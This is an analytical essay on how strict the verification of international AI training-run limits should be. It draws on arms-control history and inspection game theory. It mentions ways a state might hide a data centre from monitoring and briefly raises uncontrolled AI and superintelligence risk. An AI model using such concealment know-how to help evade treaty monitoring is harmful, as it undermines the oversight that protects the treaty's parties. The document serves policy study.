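# How strict AI verification should be when no one knows whether secret progress would be decisive

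## What a verification standard is, and why AI makes it hard to set

Verification is how one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement. In arms control it has meant satellites, data exchanges and visits by inspectors. None of these catches everything, so governments that sign a treaty have to decide how much checking is enough. They do this by setting a verification standard, which specifies which violations the checks must catch, with what probability and how soon, and how many false accusations the parties will accept.

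States that agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence would need such a standard too. Setting one is harder than it was for missiles, mainly because nobody knows what a secret lead in AI would be worth, and better sensors would not resolve that uncertainty. A lead might bring a few months of better software, or it might let its holder dominate every rival permanently, and these possibilities call for very different amounts of checking.

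### What an AI agreement might limit

An obvious target is the training run, the computation that produces an AI model. A developer passes very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest runs of that time at roughly 10²⁵ operations. They expect an agreement to forbid training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a ceiling on operations or a licensing requirement, and data centres that break agreed limits on size, number or location.

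*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the job differently. One part is checking the computing that a state has declared, to see whether the data centre produced the model the state describes, in the way it describes. The other is looking for computing that the state has not declared. This could happen in a data centre that inspectors know about, if part of its running time is unaccounted for, or in one they don't know about. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

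A government determined to cheat would presumably use undeclared data centres, and it could hide them in many ways. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, but Wasil and colleagues note that its owner could bury it and pump the heat into a lake. Investigators can watch for unusual electricity demand, but the owner could put the data centre inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of checking, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, and think that states could in time become confident in them. For now, they expect a determined state to get round the technical layers, which still need a good deal of research, and they call the effectiveness of the human layers unclear. An AI treaty would therefore begin with imperfect detection, and its parties would have to decide how much imperfection to accept.

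### The four parts of a standard

A specimen shows the parts best. Suppose two governments agree that their inspectors must have at least an 80 per cent chance of noticing an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, within 60 days of its start, while wrongly accusing a compliant state no more than once in ten years. (These figures are invented.)

The violation is the undeclared run above 10²⁶ operations, and the parties have agreed to risk missing anything smaller. The detection probability, the chance that inspectors notice a violation if it takes place, is 80 per cent, which leaves a miss probability of 20 per cent. Inspectors have 60 days to detect the violation. Whether that is fast enough depends on the response window, the time between when somebody could first notice a violation and when nobody can respond to it any longer. If the window is 50 days long, a detection on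 day 60 comes too late for a response. The last figure limits false alarms, which are findings of violation against a state that is complying.

Improving one of these parts can worsen another. Inspectors who want to miss less can treat weaker signals as suspicious, such as a small unexplained rise in a data centre's power use, but then innocent causes will also trigger alarms. If a test wrongly flags an honest data centre in one out of a hundred monthly checks, using it on fifty honest data centres will produce an average of six false accusations a year. Inspectors can reduce that number by waiting for more evidence, but waiting uses up the response window.

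There is also no obvious probability of detection to require. Allan Krass described the difficulty in *The politics of verification*, a study of nuclear arms control published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1985. A government that takes the detector's point of view will want about a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret nuclear test, while one that takes the cheater's point of view may accept 30 per cent, on the theory that this risk of exposure will deter most cheaters. Krass saw no objective way to choose between the two figures. The choice depends on how hostile the parties are, and on the gains from a successful violation and the losses from a failed one, and he doubted that anyone could quantify these.

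### The American test: "adequate", then "effective"

American officials still had to choose, because they were negotiating with the Soviet Union over long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to agreements in 1972 and 1979. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, and do so in time for the United States to respond.

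That test is designed to tolerate small violations. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate this was safe because of what he called a "double bind". He argued that cheating small enough to hide would make no military difference and would hardly justify the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be visible in time to respond.

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman gave a numerical example of this in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper they wrote for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. A new missile has to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors could watch every stage but the first. If the chance of catching the Soviets at each of the other four is only 0.5, which Milburn and Watman thought much too low, the chance of missing them at all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06.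 Since a major weapon needed at least ten years to get from research to deployment, the warning would very probably come early. This calculation slightly overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that the stages are independent, and a state that has found one good hiding place may well use it for the next stage too. Even so, the state would have to keep the program hidden for years, and a single piece of bad luck could expose it.

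The Reagan administration replaced the SALT-era test of "adequate" verification, which American conservatives had come to regard as an excuse, with "effective" verification. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, an advocacy group on the American right, calls the new test more stringent and says it meant an emphasis on on-site inspection. He reviews the assumptions of the SALT years and rejects them all, including that the mere possibility of detection deters and that hidden gains are too small to matter. His best example is a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Soviets built in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. By his account, American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody had thought to look there, and once it was found, officials in Washington argued over what to do. Dewey was writing as an advocate, but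 his complaint about the response is a serious one for any standard, because detection deters only if it has consequences.

Krass, in the SIPRI study, thought the new word, "effective", was "little more than a semantic and symbolic device", and later usage supports him. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for members of Congress, defines an "effectively verifiable" treaty as one under which the United States is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The 1970s definition of "adequate" was nearly identical, with the same two key phrases, "militarily significant" and "in time to respond". The practice of verification did change, since American and Russian treaties from the 1980s onwards provided for inspectors on the ground as well as satellites.

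They also remained matters of opinion. Analysts can report what a satellite recorded, but deciding whether it amounts to a violation, and whether the violation matters, is more a political process than a technical one, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of American diplomats, assumes that no agreement is 100 per cent verifiable and offers three questions for judging whether one is verifiable enough. One of them, which no inspector can answer, is whether the injured state has remedies that could reverse the damage in time.

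### Three schools, and what divided them

In 1983 the analyst G. C. Buchan sorted Americans who argued about verification into three schools, and Krass organized his SIPRI account around them. Members of the substantive school care about violations that would alter the military balance, and Brown's double bind expresses their view. Gerard Smith, who had led the American team in the first SALT negotiation, belonged to this school. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of a series of breaches, he replied that none had substantial military significance.

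The legalistic school holds that every breach matters. On this view, a small violation is evidence about the other party's character and may be a test of resolve, and a government that lets small violations pass will lose credibility when it objects to large ones. This reasoning has some merit, but catching every violation requires much closer monitoring, and as Krass points out, the false alarm rate rises with sensitivity.

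Members of the metaphysical school, who would probably not have chosen that name, presume that the other side is cheating and want proof that it is not. One senator of this persuasion asked Brown how his wife would take the news that he had been "adequately" faithful to her, and Brown said that it would depend on the alternative. The school's favourite saying was that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Krass objected that this is true by definition, so no evidence can count for or against it, and that a verification system that has to prove the complete absence of cheating is bound to fail.

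The joke reflects Krass's own view that without some working agreement on adequacy, there would be no arms control at all. He openly sides with the substantive school, which may color his account. More usefully, he observes that people chose a school, and so a standard, mainly according to whether they thought a marginal advantage mattered, and that sensors had little to do with it. Those who thought, as Smith did, that nuclear weapons served only to deter other nuclear weapons believed that a country able to retaliate could tolerate even a sizeable Soviet advantage, so they accepted a loose standard. Others thought that superiority could be used to coerce, so they wanted to catch much smaller violations. Paul Nitze, a leading critic of SALT II, warned that the treaty might leave America its minimum deterrent and still give the Soviets superiority.

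Krass shows this by quoting officials and experts, which is much weaker evidence than a count, and the influence may sometimes have run the other way. He himself reports that many officials who called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable already opposed any such ban. For them, the strict standard was a respectable way to reject it. The link still makes sense logically, however strong the historical evidence is, because nobody can say how large a violation is worth catching without some idea of what a violation of that size would do.

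### A standard written in numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to keep states from diverting material to bombs, has come closest to writing down a verification standard. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the agency's mandate referred to the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defined neither term. In 1977 a group of technical advisers proposed figures for quantity, detection time, detection probability and the probability of a false alarm, the same four parts described above. The advisers called these figures provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them only as guidelines.

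A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. The agency sets it at 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goals depend on how much work it would take to turn the material into a weapon. They are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use, three months if the same material is still inside spent reactor fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment, such as low-enriched uranium. The agency scores itself separately on quantity and timeliness. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that the agency has given quantity more weight in its overall evaluation.

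Even these figures are not very consistent. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn uranium metal into finished bomb parts in seven to ten days. Cochran finds this reasonable, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. But the agency aims to detect diversion of that metal within a month, so a state could finish the parts weeks before inspectors were due to notice. Cochran thinks a month is also far too short for diplomatic pressure to do any good. He argues that the significant quantities are about eight times too large, and that lack of money and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA expects better detection to deter more but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

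In 1984 two Princeton researchers, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi, proposed a standard for verifying a halt to the production of bomb material by states that already had large arsenals. Verification would be adequate if it had a reasonable chance of catching secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. By the SIPRI study's arithmetic, this allows a cheater up to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year, which is 260 times what the IAEA treats as significant. A cheater could make at least 1,000 warheads a year from that amount. Brown warned that a president who accepted such a figure would quite likely read about it on the front page of the *New York Times*.

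Both figures are defensible. Twenty-five kilograms could give a state its first bomb and change its position entirely, whereas a state with many thousands of warheads gains little from another thousand. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, based a theory on the same idea in 1961. He argued that ten hidden weapons matter much more against an arsenal of fifty than against one of 5,000, so inspection should grow as arsenals shrink. Krass objected that demands for inspection had since grown along with arsenals, because fear and suspicion had grown too. That is a fair criticism of Wiesner's political forecast, but his military point still holds. AI negotiators would need a similar way to judge military effect, but they don't know whether a secret training run would matter as much as a first bomb or as little as a five-thousandth.

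### Why the test gives no answer for AI

Two terms from the debate over advanced AI help explain why a verification standard is hard to set. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does much of the AI research. A steep rise might take only weeks or months if each generation of systems helps build the next, or many years if chip supply or slow experiments hold the research back. A decisive strategic advantage ("decisive" for short) is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over rivals. Many useful leads fall short of that. For example, a state that breaks its rival's codes for a year gains a real advantage, but the rival recovers.

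A fast takeoff would make a decisive lead easier to get, since a head start of a few months might widen instead of shrinking. But it would not guarantee one, because the leader would still have to turn more capable AI into power over another state, which may have nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about whether takeoff will be fast and whether it would produce a decisive lead.

Under the American test, an undeclared training run matters if it is militarily significant and the other side can't respond in time. Both judgments depend on how fast one believes takeoff will be. If takeoff is slow, a run of ten times the permitted size may yield a model that the other side can match within a year or so. A member of the substantive school would let that run pass, since the other side can resume its own training and catch up. If takeoff is fast, the same run, or perhaps one barely over the limit, may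 start an advance that nobody else can match, and the time to respond may run out before the inspectors agree on their report.

Wasil and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they define early warning. They want detection to come before the cheater has gained "any meaningful unauthorized advantage", so their standard depends on what counts as "meaningful", much as the one in the SALT hearings depended on what counted as "militarily significant". Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors may establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train without establishing that staying below that number keeps anyone safe.

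Brown's double bind is also weaker for AI. It worked for missiles because the size of the programme determined both how visible the cheating was and how much it mattered. In AI, size still affects visibility, because more chips draw more power and give off more heat. But how much the cheating matters depends on what the trained system can do, especially how well it does AI research. A violation could therefore be small enough to hide and still matter, which Brown ruled out.

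The calculation in the Mershon Center paper transfers to AI no better. It is based on four visible stages spread over ten years. A state starting from nothing would also pass through visible stages, because it has to obtain chips, put up a building and find electricity before it can train anything. But a state that already runs large declared data centres could skip those steps and misuse the centres it has, and the training run might take a few months. If there are two stages instead of four, with the same 0.5 chance of escaping detection at each, the overall chance of escape rises from 0.06 to 0.25. An 18-month blind spot like the one over Krasnoyarsk, which was embarrassing in the 1980s, would leave time for several training runs in succession.

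Another difference from the SALT debates is that a government negotiating over AI may have no settled opinion of what a marginal advantage is worth, which makes setting a standard a problem of decision under uncertainty. Smith and Nitze each had such an opinion and could derive a standard from it. A government negotiating over AI may think a decisive lead is unlikely but be unable to rule it out, and its partner's experts may estimate very different odds.

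### A running case

An invented example makes the arguments easier to compare. Two states, A and B, agree to ban undeclared large training runs. Each must decide whether to comply or cheat in secret, and neither knows whether the lead from a secret run would be decisive. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to the cheater, in arbitrary units.

| What the state does | If the lead is not decisive | If the lead is decisive |
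|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and is caught | −2 | −2 |
| Cheats undetected | +1 | +50 |

"Caught" here means caught within the response window. A cheater discovered too late for anyone to act has in effect gone undetected.

Nobody measured these figures, and the 50 just means "very much more than 1". In the SIPRI study, Krass grants that games of this sort can describe some decisions in an interesting way, but he calls their simplifications hopelessly inadequate for real verification problems. That criticism is fair if the table is used to forecast what a state would do, but the table can still show how much the answer changes when a single unknown changes. The deterrence threshold, meaning the detection probability above which cheating is worse for the cheater than complying, is much higher in the right-hand column than in the left, and A and B have to write one treaty without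 knowing which column applies.

The parties can set the standard in four main ways. Under the expected-value position, they weigh how likely it is that a secret lead would be decisive, and require enough detection that a cheater should expect to lose more than it gains. Under the precautionary position, they write the standard as if the lead were certain to be decisive, because they could not survive wrongly assuming that it wasn't. Under the regret position, they compare the possible results of each standard with those of the best choice in hindsight, and pick the standard whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under the adaptive position, they start with a standard both can accept now and agree in advance on what evidence of AI capability will make it stricter.

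## The expected-value position: enough detection to make cheating a bad bet

The best argument for tolerating some undetected cheating is that verification is mainly meant to deter cheating, and catching it afterwards is second best. If a 75 per cent chance of exposure is enough to make a government leave its spare chips idle, raising the chance to 99 per cent doesn't improve compliance. It does put more inspectors on foreign soil, where they see more secrets and raise more false alarms, both of which make governments refuse to sign.

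The same reasoning applies to ticket inspections on public transport. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines recovered only about half the cost of the city's inspectors. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated how often inspectors should check passengers. If the chance of being checked on a journey equals the fare divided by the fine, dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, checking one journey in twenty is enough. Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures were close to this rule.

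His ticket model is an inspection game, a mathematical model of an inspector and an inspected party who may break a rule. The American arms control agency commissioned some of the first of these models in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first wave of work to 1961–68, which focused on a nuclear test ban. Researchers then turned to civilian nuclear material, and after 1985 to more far-reaching treaties.

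### The deterrence threshold

In Avenhaus's arms control game, a state that complies gets 0. A state that cheats loses *b* if inspectors catch it and gains *d* if they don't. Call the detection probability *p*. On average, cheating is then worth

−*b* × *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)

The state does better by complying whenever this is below zero, that is, when *d* × (1 − *p*) is smaller than *b* × *p*. Moving all the terms with *p* to one side gives *d* < *p* × (*b* + *d*), and so

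*p* > *d* / (*b* + *d*)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. Only the ratio of gain to penalty affects it, so doubling both leaves it where it was.

Officials have often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that to show a state will want to comply, an analyst has to work out what it would get by cheating. An analyst can do this and still believe that nearly every state is honest.

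In the running case the penalty is 2. If a secret lead is not decisive, the gain is 1 and the threshold is 1/3, or 33 per cent. If the lead is decisive, the gain is 50 and the threshold is 50/52, or 96 per cent. A government that doesn't know which is true can weight the two gains by their probabilities. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the lead is decisive, it expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, so its threshold is 5.9/7.9, or 75 per cent.

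| Would-be cheater's estimate that a lead would be decisive | Expected gain if undetected | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 33% |
| 1% | 1.49 | 43% |
| 5% | 3.45 | 63% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 75% |
| 50% | 25.5 | 93% |
| 100% | 50 | 96% |

Even a small chance that secret progress would be decisive raises the standard steeply, and two thirds of the whole rise comes before the estimate reaches 10 per cent. That a decisive lead is "unlikely" is therefore a weak reason to set the question aside. Two experts who put the odds at 1 per cent and 10 per cent might both call it unlikely, yet their standards would differ by 32 points. The gap between estimates of 50 and 100 per cent seems much larger, but it changes the standard by less than 4 points.

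The invented prize value of 50 matters as much as the odds of decisiveness. With a prize of 500, a 1 per cent chance of decisiveness already produces a threshold of 75 per cent. To set a standard, a government therefore needs some idea of how much its rival wants to dominate, as well as a forecast of takeoff.

Deterrence depends on what the potential cheater believes. Suppose A's experts put the chance that secret progress would be decisive at 1 per cent and B's put it at 10. If A settles for a 43 per cent chance of catching B because its own experts' estimate supports that figure, B will cheat, even if A is right about takeoff and B is wrong. If the estimates were reversed, A would demand a 75 per cent chance of detection when 43 per cent would be enough to deter B. The same applies to the other quantities in the formula, because B responds to the detection probability and penalty it expects,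 whatever the true values are.

### What the last few points cost

The way the cost of detection grows also supports this position. For example, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that AI chips carry a sealed processor that can confirm what the chip does. Because a state might try to slip doctored devices through the factory, testers would examine a random sample of the finished ones, perhaps one in a thousand. If a batch contains 1,000 doctored devices, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

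The same arithmetic gives the sampling rate for any other detection target. A 33 per cent chance of catching that batch requires testing one device in about 2,500, a 75 per cent chance one in 730, and a 96 per cent chance one in 310. The strictest of these standards needs eight times as much laboratory work as the loosest, and certainty would mean testing nearly every device. These figures rest on the generous assumption that testers recognise every doctored device they examine. A search for hidden data centres would presumably run into diminishing returns too, because inspectors look in the likely places first.

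### Two old tolerances

Seismologists and officials had a version of this argument over nuclear tests. They could use the signal strength and background noise at each station to calculate the chance that a network of seismographs would detect an explosion of a given size, but they disagreed about how high that chance should be. In his SIPRI study, Krass cites a 1981 review by A. Douglas for the demand for 90 per cent, and a 1983 paper by Sykes, Evernden and Cifuentes for the view that 30 per cent would deter cheating.

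Under the threshold formula, each detection figure implies a ratio of gain to penalty. A 30 per cent chance of detection deters only if the gain from a secret test is less than about 0.43 of the penalty for getting caught. If deterrence takes a 90 per cent chance, the cheater must think the gain is worth nine times the penalty. These ratios differ by a factor of 21, which suggests that the dispute is more about payoffs than seismology. But the comparison may be unfair to the 90 per cent camp, because a government may also have to assure its legislature that the other side is complying. A 30 per cent chance of detecting a test would give it little evidence for that assurance, even if no test takes place.

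Von Hippel and Levi's proposal to halt the production of bomb material was bolder, since they accepted that inspectors might miss enough material for about 1,000 warheads a year. In expected-value terms this is reasonable if *d* is small, as it was for a superpower in the 1980s. Krass found it hard to imagine that secretly expanding a stockpile by one per cent a year would upset the strategic balance. He adds that the cheater would also have to build the warheads, provide missiles or aircraft to carry them and work them into its war plans without anyone noticing.

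AI may offer neither reassurance. A trained model needs no warhead or missile, and nobody can say what one per cent of a decisive lead would be. Negotiators could still use a general rule from Krass's study, which is to multiply the chance of a successful violation by the harm it would do. Under this rule, a trivial violation poses little risk even if it is easy, and a sudden "break-out" from a treaty poses a serious risk even if it is unlikely. The expected-value position applies the rule to AI without treating either factor as certain.

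### False alarms, and the inspector who speaks first

So far a complying state has had nothing to fear. In practice inspectors may accuse it anyway. If a false alarm has probability α and costs the accused state *f*, complying is worth −*f*α instead of 0, and the threshold rises to

(*d* + *f*α) / (*b* + *d*)

Modest rates of false alarm barely raise the detection threshold. With a cost of 1 and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the 33 per cent threshold in the running case becomes 37 per cent, and the 75 per cent threshold becomes 76. If inspectors accused half of all honest states, the 33 per cent threshold would rise to 50, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply.

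False alarms do more damage through their effect on the inspector's incentives. In Avenhaus's game they also hurt the inspector, so an inspector who felt sure that the state was complying would rather not inspect, and the state would then gain by cheating. As a result, the inspector sometimes skips the inspection and the state sometimes cheats. How often the state cheats depends on the inspector's payoffs. If the inspector gains ten times as much from catching a violation as it loses from a false alarm, and inspections have an 80 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the state cheats about once in 160 opportunities.

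That would be a fine record for an ordinary regulator, but it is not obviously good enough where one violation might be decisive, and a change in the rules of the game can remove it.

The change is to let the inspector commit publicly to an inspection plan before the other side moves. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Maschler (1966) gave an early version of it in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. In his game, only the inspector can announce its strategy, because the other party has already promised to comply and can't announce that it intends to cheat. Under an AI treaty, A and B would each play both parts, so each could publish its inspection plan but not a plan to cheat.

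In Avenhaus's version, the inspector chooses how sensitive its tests are. More sensitive tests catch more cheating but also raise more false alarms. The inspector announces the lowest sensitivity at which cheating is no better than complying, and the state then complies. At that sensitivity the state has no preference between the two, so a real inspector would want a small margin. Sensitivity beyond that margin only produces more false accusations, which both players want to avoid, as the textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to inspections over time and again found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies.

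Much of the expected-value position's practical appeal comes from leadership, the inspector's ability to commit publicly to a standard in advance. A treaty that includes the standard makes this commitment, so each side knows what inspections it will face. This works only if the other side believes the commitment. After ten years without finding a violation, an inspector will be tempted to save money by inspecting less, and the other side knows that.

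Letting potential cheats know the odds of detection conflicts with intelligence agencies' habit of secrecy. Krass, in the SIPRI study, thinks that some uncertainty about what the other side can see discourages cheating. But Paul Warnke, who led the American team in SALT II, suspected that American monitoring was better than Moscow realised, and that the Soviets would worry more about cheating if they knew a little more. Both can be right if the inspector publishes how much it inspects and how well, but keeps the dates and places secret. Munich passengers, for example, can know that inspectors check one journey in twenty without knowing which one.

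But commitment can't make up for too few inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) models an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and a state that can count the visits as they happen. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the state complies while visits remain but is free to cheat after the last one.

The smallest case has one visit and two periods. If the penalty is twice the size of the gain, then under the formula in von Stengel's paper the inspector visits in the first period with a probability of one in four. When that happens, the state knows that the second period is safe and cheats in it. A treaty that gave each side six challenge inspections a year might therefore deter cheating only until the inspections ran out, perhaps in October. The obvious remedy is to keep some inspections in reserve or renew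 the quota at random times.

### A rival whose payoffs nobody knows

All these inspectors know what the other side stands to gain, but an AI inspector wouldn't, because the gain depends on what the rival's leaders privately think about takeoff. In "Inspector leadership with incomplete information" (1991), Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir modelled an inspector that has to announce its strategy without knowing the other side's payoffs.

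In the running case, suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B's leaders are sceptics, who put the chance that secret progress would be decisive at 1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that they are believers, who put it at 10 per cent. A would be mistaken to base the standard on the average of these estimates, which is 2.8 per cent and gives a detection threshold of 54 per cent. Sceptics already comply at 43 per cent and believers still cheat at 54 per cent, so the extra 11 percentage points of detection would deter nobody else.

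A's sensible choices are to detect a little over 43 per cent of violations or a little over 75 per cent. At 44 per cent, A accepts a one-in-five chance that B cheats. It would miss 56 per cent of violations, so the chance that B cheats undetected is 11 per cent. At 76 per cent, A deters both types of rival. Which is better depends on how burdensome the extra detection is for A and how badly an undetected violation would hurt it. If the harm is large enough, deterring even a type of rival that A thinks unlikely should be worth the burden.

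In reality, governments would hold a range of views on whether secret progress would be decisive, and those views would change. A laboratory result that looks like the start of a fast takeoff could convince a sceptical government within a week, while the treaty's detection standard stayed at 44 per cent.

### Catching it in time

A cheater usually gains less from a violation found after three months than from one found after a year, so Avenhaus assumes that the gain grows steadily until detection. In his model, inspectors examine a facility thoroughly at the end of each year, when they are sure to find any violation, and make one lighter visit during the year. The cheater gains *d* from a full year of cheating and proportionally less from a shorter period, and loses *b* whenever the inspectors find the violation.

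With only the year-end inspection, the penalty *b* has to exceed *d*. Adding a perfectly reliable mid-year visit halves the required penalty, because a cheater then gets only six months, whether it starts in January or waits until after the visit. If the visit misses half of all violations, the required penalty is two thirds of *d*, and the best date for the visit is earlier, at the end of April. An unreliable visit makes starting in January more attractive, so the inspector visits earlier to limit the gains from doing so.

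Those figures assume that the state knows when the visit has taken place. If it can't tell, the inspector can choose the date at random, and by Avenhaus's formulas a perfect visit then deters with a penalty of only about 37 per cent of *d*. For AI, this favours methods that hide their timing from the inspected state, such as remote readings of chips at random times, over visits by inspectors whose visa applications would alert it.

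In a fast takeoff, each month of secret work would add more to a cheater's lead than the last, so an assumption of steady growth fits poorly. This makes it more important to detect cheating early. If a secret lead doubled every two months, a cheater discovered after six months would have an eighth of the lead it would have had after twelve.

### When the penalty is the race itself

In Avenhaus's games, the penalty for cheating is just a number. Aarne and Petrie explain where it could come from in an appendix on the stability of AI agreements. They model two powers that have agreed to limits and monitor each other. Once either detects a violation by the other, the agreement collapses and an unrestricted race begins. Nobody imposes sanctions, so the cheater's penalty is having to win and survive the race.

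The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured against cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or AI systems that nobody controls. Both sides then get 0, and so does a state that merely loses.
- P(W | D) is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. If detection is quick, the cheater has almost no head start and the figure is close to 0.5. If detection is slow, it may be much higher.

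A state prefers to keep the agreement when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie take a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 0.1. The agreement then holds as long as the first cheater's chance of winning stays below 0.74, and they find it plausible that their chips could reveal a violation fast enough to keep it there. They also derive the P(doom) above which no state would want to race. They print it as 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). In the example, the correct figure is 0.33 instead of 0.67, so agreements are easier to sustain than they claim. If U(W) is above 2, agreements are harder to sustain than they claim.

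How reassuring this is depends on the inputs. For P(doom) they rely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer put at least a 5 per cent chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they argue that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that. That is reasonable, but deterrence again depends on what the would-be cheater believes, and the survey did not poll heads of government.

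The value of winning, U(W), is less certain. They estimate that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, but they use 1.5 because states may care mostly about keeping what they have. With a U(W) of 2, the permitted chance of winning falls from 0.74 to 0.56, which leaves little room for a head start. With a U(W) of 10, even instant detection would not keep the agreement stable unless the state put the risk of catastrophe above 80 per cent. They also concede that real governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. Counting the two as equally bad makes racing look worse than it is, and correcting this would make cheating more tempting, especially where P(doom) is low.

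One of their results is that a state that gets around the chip controls could have a better chance of winning if the chips physically block forbidden computations than if they only report them, even though blocking seems safer. The state would race ahead while its rivals' chips were still blocked. Under an agreement that relies on reporting, rivals can respond at once, which keeps the head start small but makes the race very sudden if the agreement does break down.

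### A winner nobody can punish

The main objection to this position is that a penalty needs somebody able to impose it. A state that wins decisively has, by definition, no rival left who can. Its penalty, *b*, falls towards zero, and the detection threshold, *d*/(*b* + *d*), rises towards 100 per cent. In the decisive column of the running case, cutting the penalty from 2 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 96 to 99 per cent, and with no penalty only certain detection is enough. On this view, the formula works for fare dodgers and missile cheats but fails when cheating would be decisive, which is the case that worries people most.

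Defenders of the position can reply that the other side can punish cheating before the outcome is settled. If inspectors find the secret run while the AI it produces is still too weak to protect its owner, the other side can resume its own training, apply sanctions or threaten worse, and so prevent a decisive lead. The running case already assumes early detection, since "caught" there means caught within the response window. The objection then applies only to late detection.

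This reply is sound, but cancelling the gain is not enough. If a cheater who got caught merely ended up where it started, it would lose nothing by trying, and any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. Some of the necessary loss is automatic, because the cheater has wasted a great deal of computing and wrecked an agreement that it may have valued, as in Aarne and Petrie's model. The rest depends on the other side's willingness to respond. Dewey's complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Washington found and then argued over, applies here with more force, because a cheater goes unpunished if the argument lasts as long as the response window. A response that both sides have written down in advance would deter a cheater more than one its rival has yet to think of.

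The reply also makes the speed of detection matter as much as its probability. Suppose inspectors have a 25 per cent chance each month of spotting a secret run, and that the months are independent. With a response window of a year, their overall chance is 97 per cent, enough to deter even a state that is certain a lead would be decisive. With five months it is 76 per cent, just enough to deter a state that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance a lead would be decisive. With two months it is 44 per cent, enough to deter only a state that puts that chance at about 1 per cent. A fast takeoff would both shorten the window and make a decisive lead more likely, so inspectors would have the least time to catch the governments that most need deterring. With a two-month window, they would have to raise their monthly chance from 25 per cent to about 80 per cent to deter a state that was certain a lead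 would be decisive.

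## The precautionary position: design for the worst case

All these thresholds assume that a government weighs its odds before cheating. But a government may misjudge its chance of exposure, or be desperate enough to accept it, and then the other side's only protection is the inspectors' ability to catch the violation. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that some government cheats, however good detection is. If inspectors miss a quarter of violations, the chance that at least one secret run succeeds within twenty years is 22 per cent. If they miss one in 25, it is 4 per cent. Supporters of the precautionary position find even the lower figure hard to accept, because a single success could end in permanent domination or human extinction. They would set the standard as if a secret lead were certain to be decisive, which in the running example means a detection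 probability of at least 96 per cent.

The most detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. It contrasts this treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so a superintelligence treaty with that record would have failed.

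Scher and colleagues' argument does not require certainty about the danger. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments already impose strict safeguards against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Like the deterrence threshold, this is expected-value reasoning, but it starts from what everybody would lose rather than what the cheater would gain.

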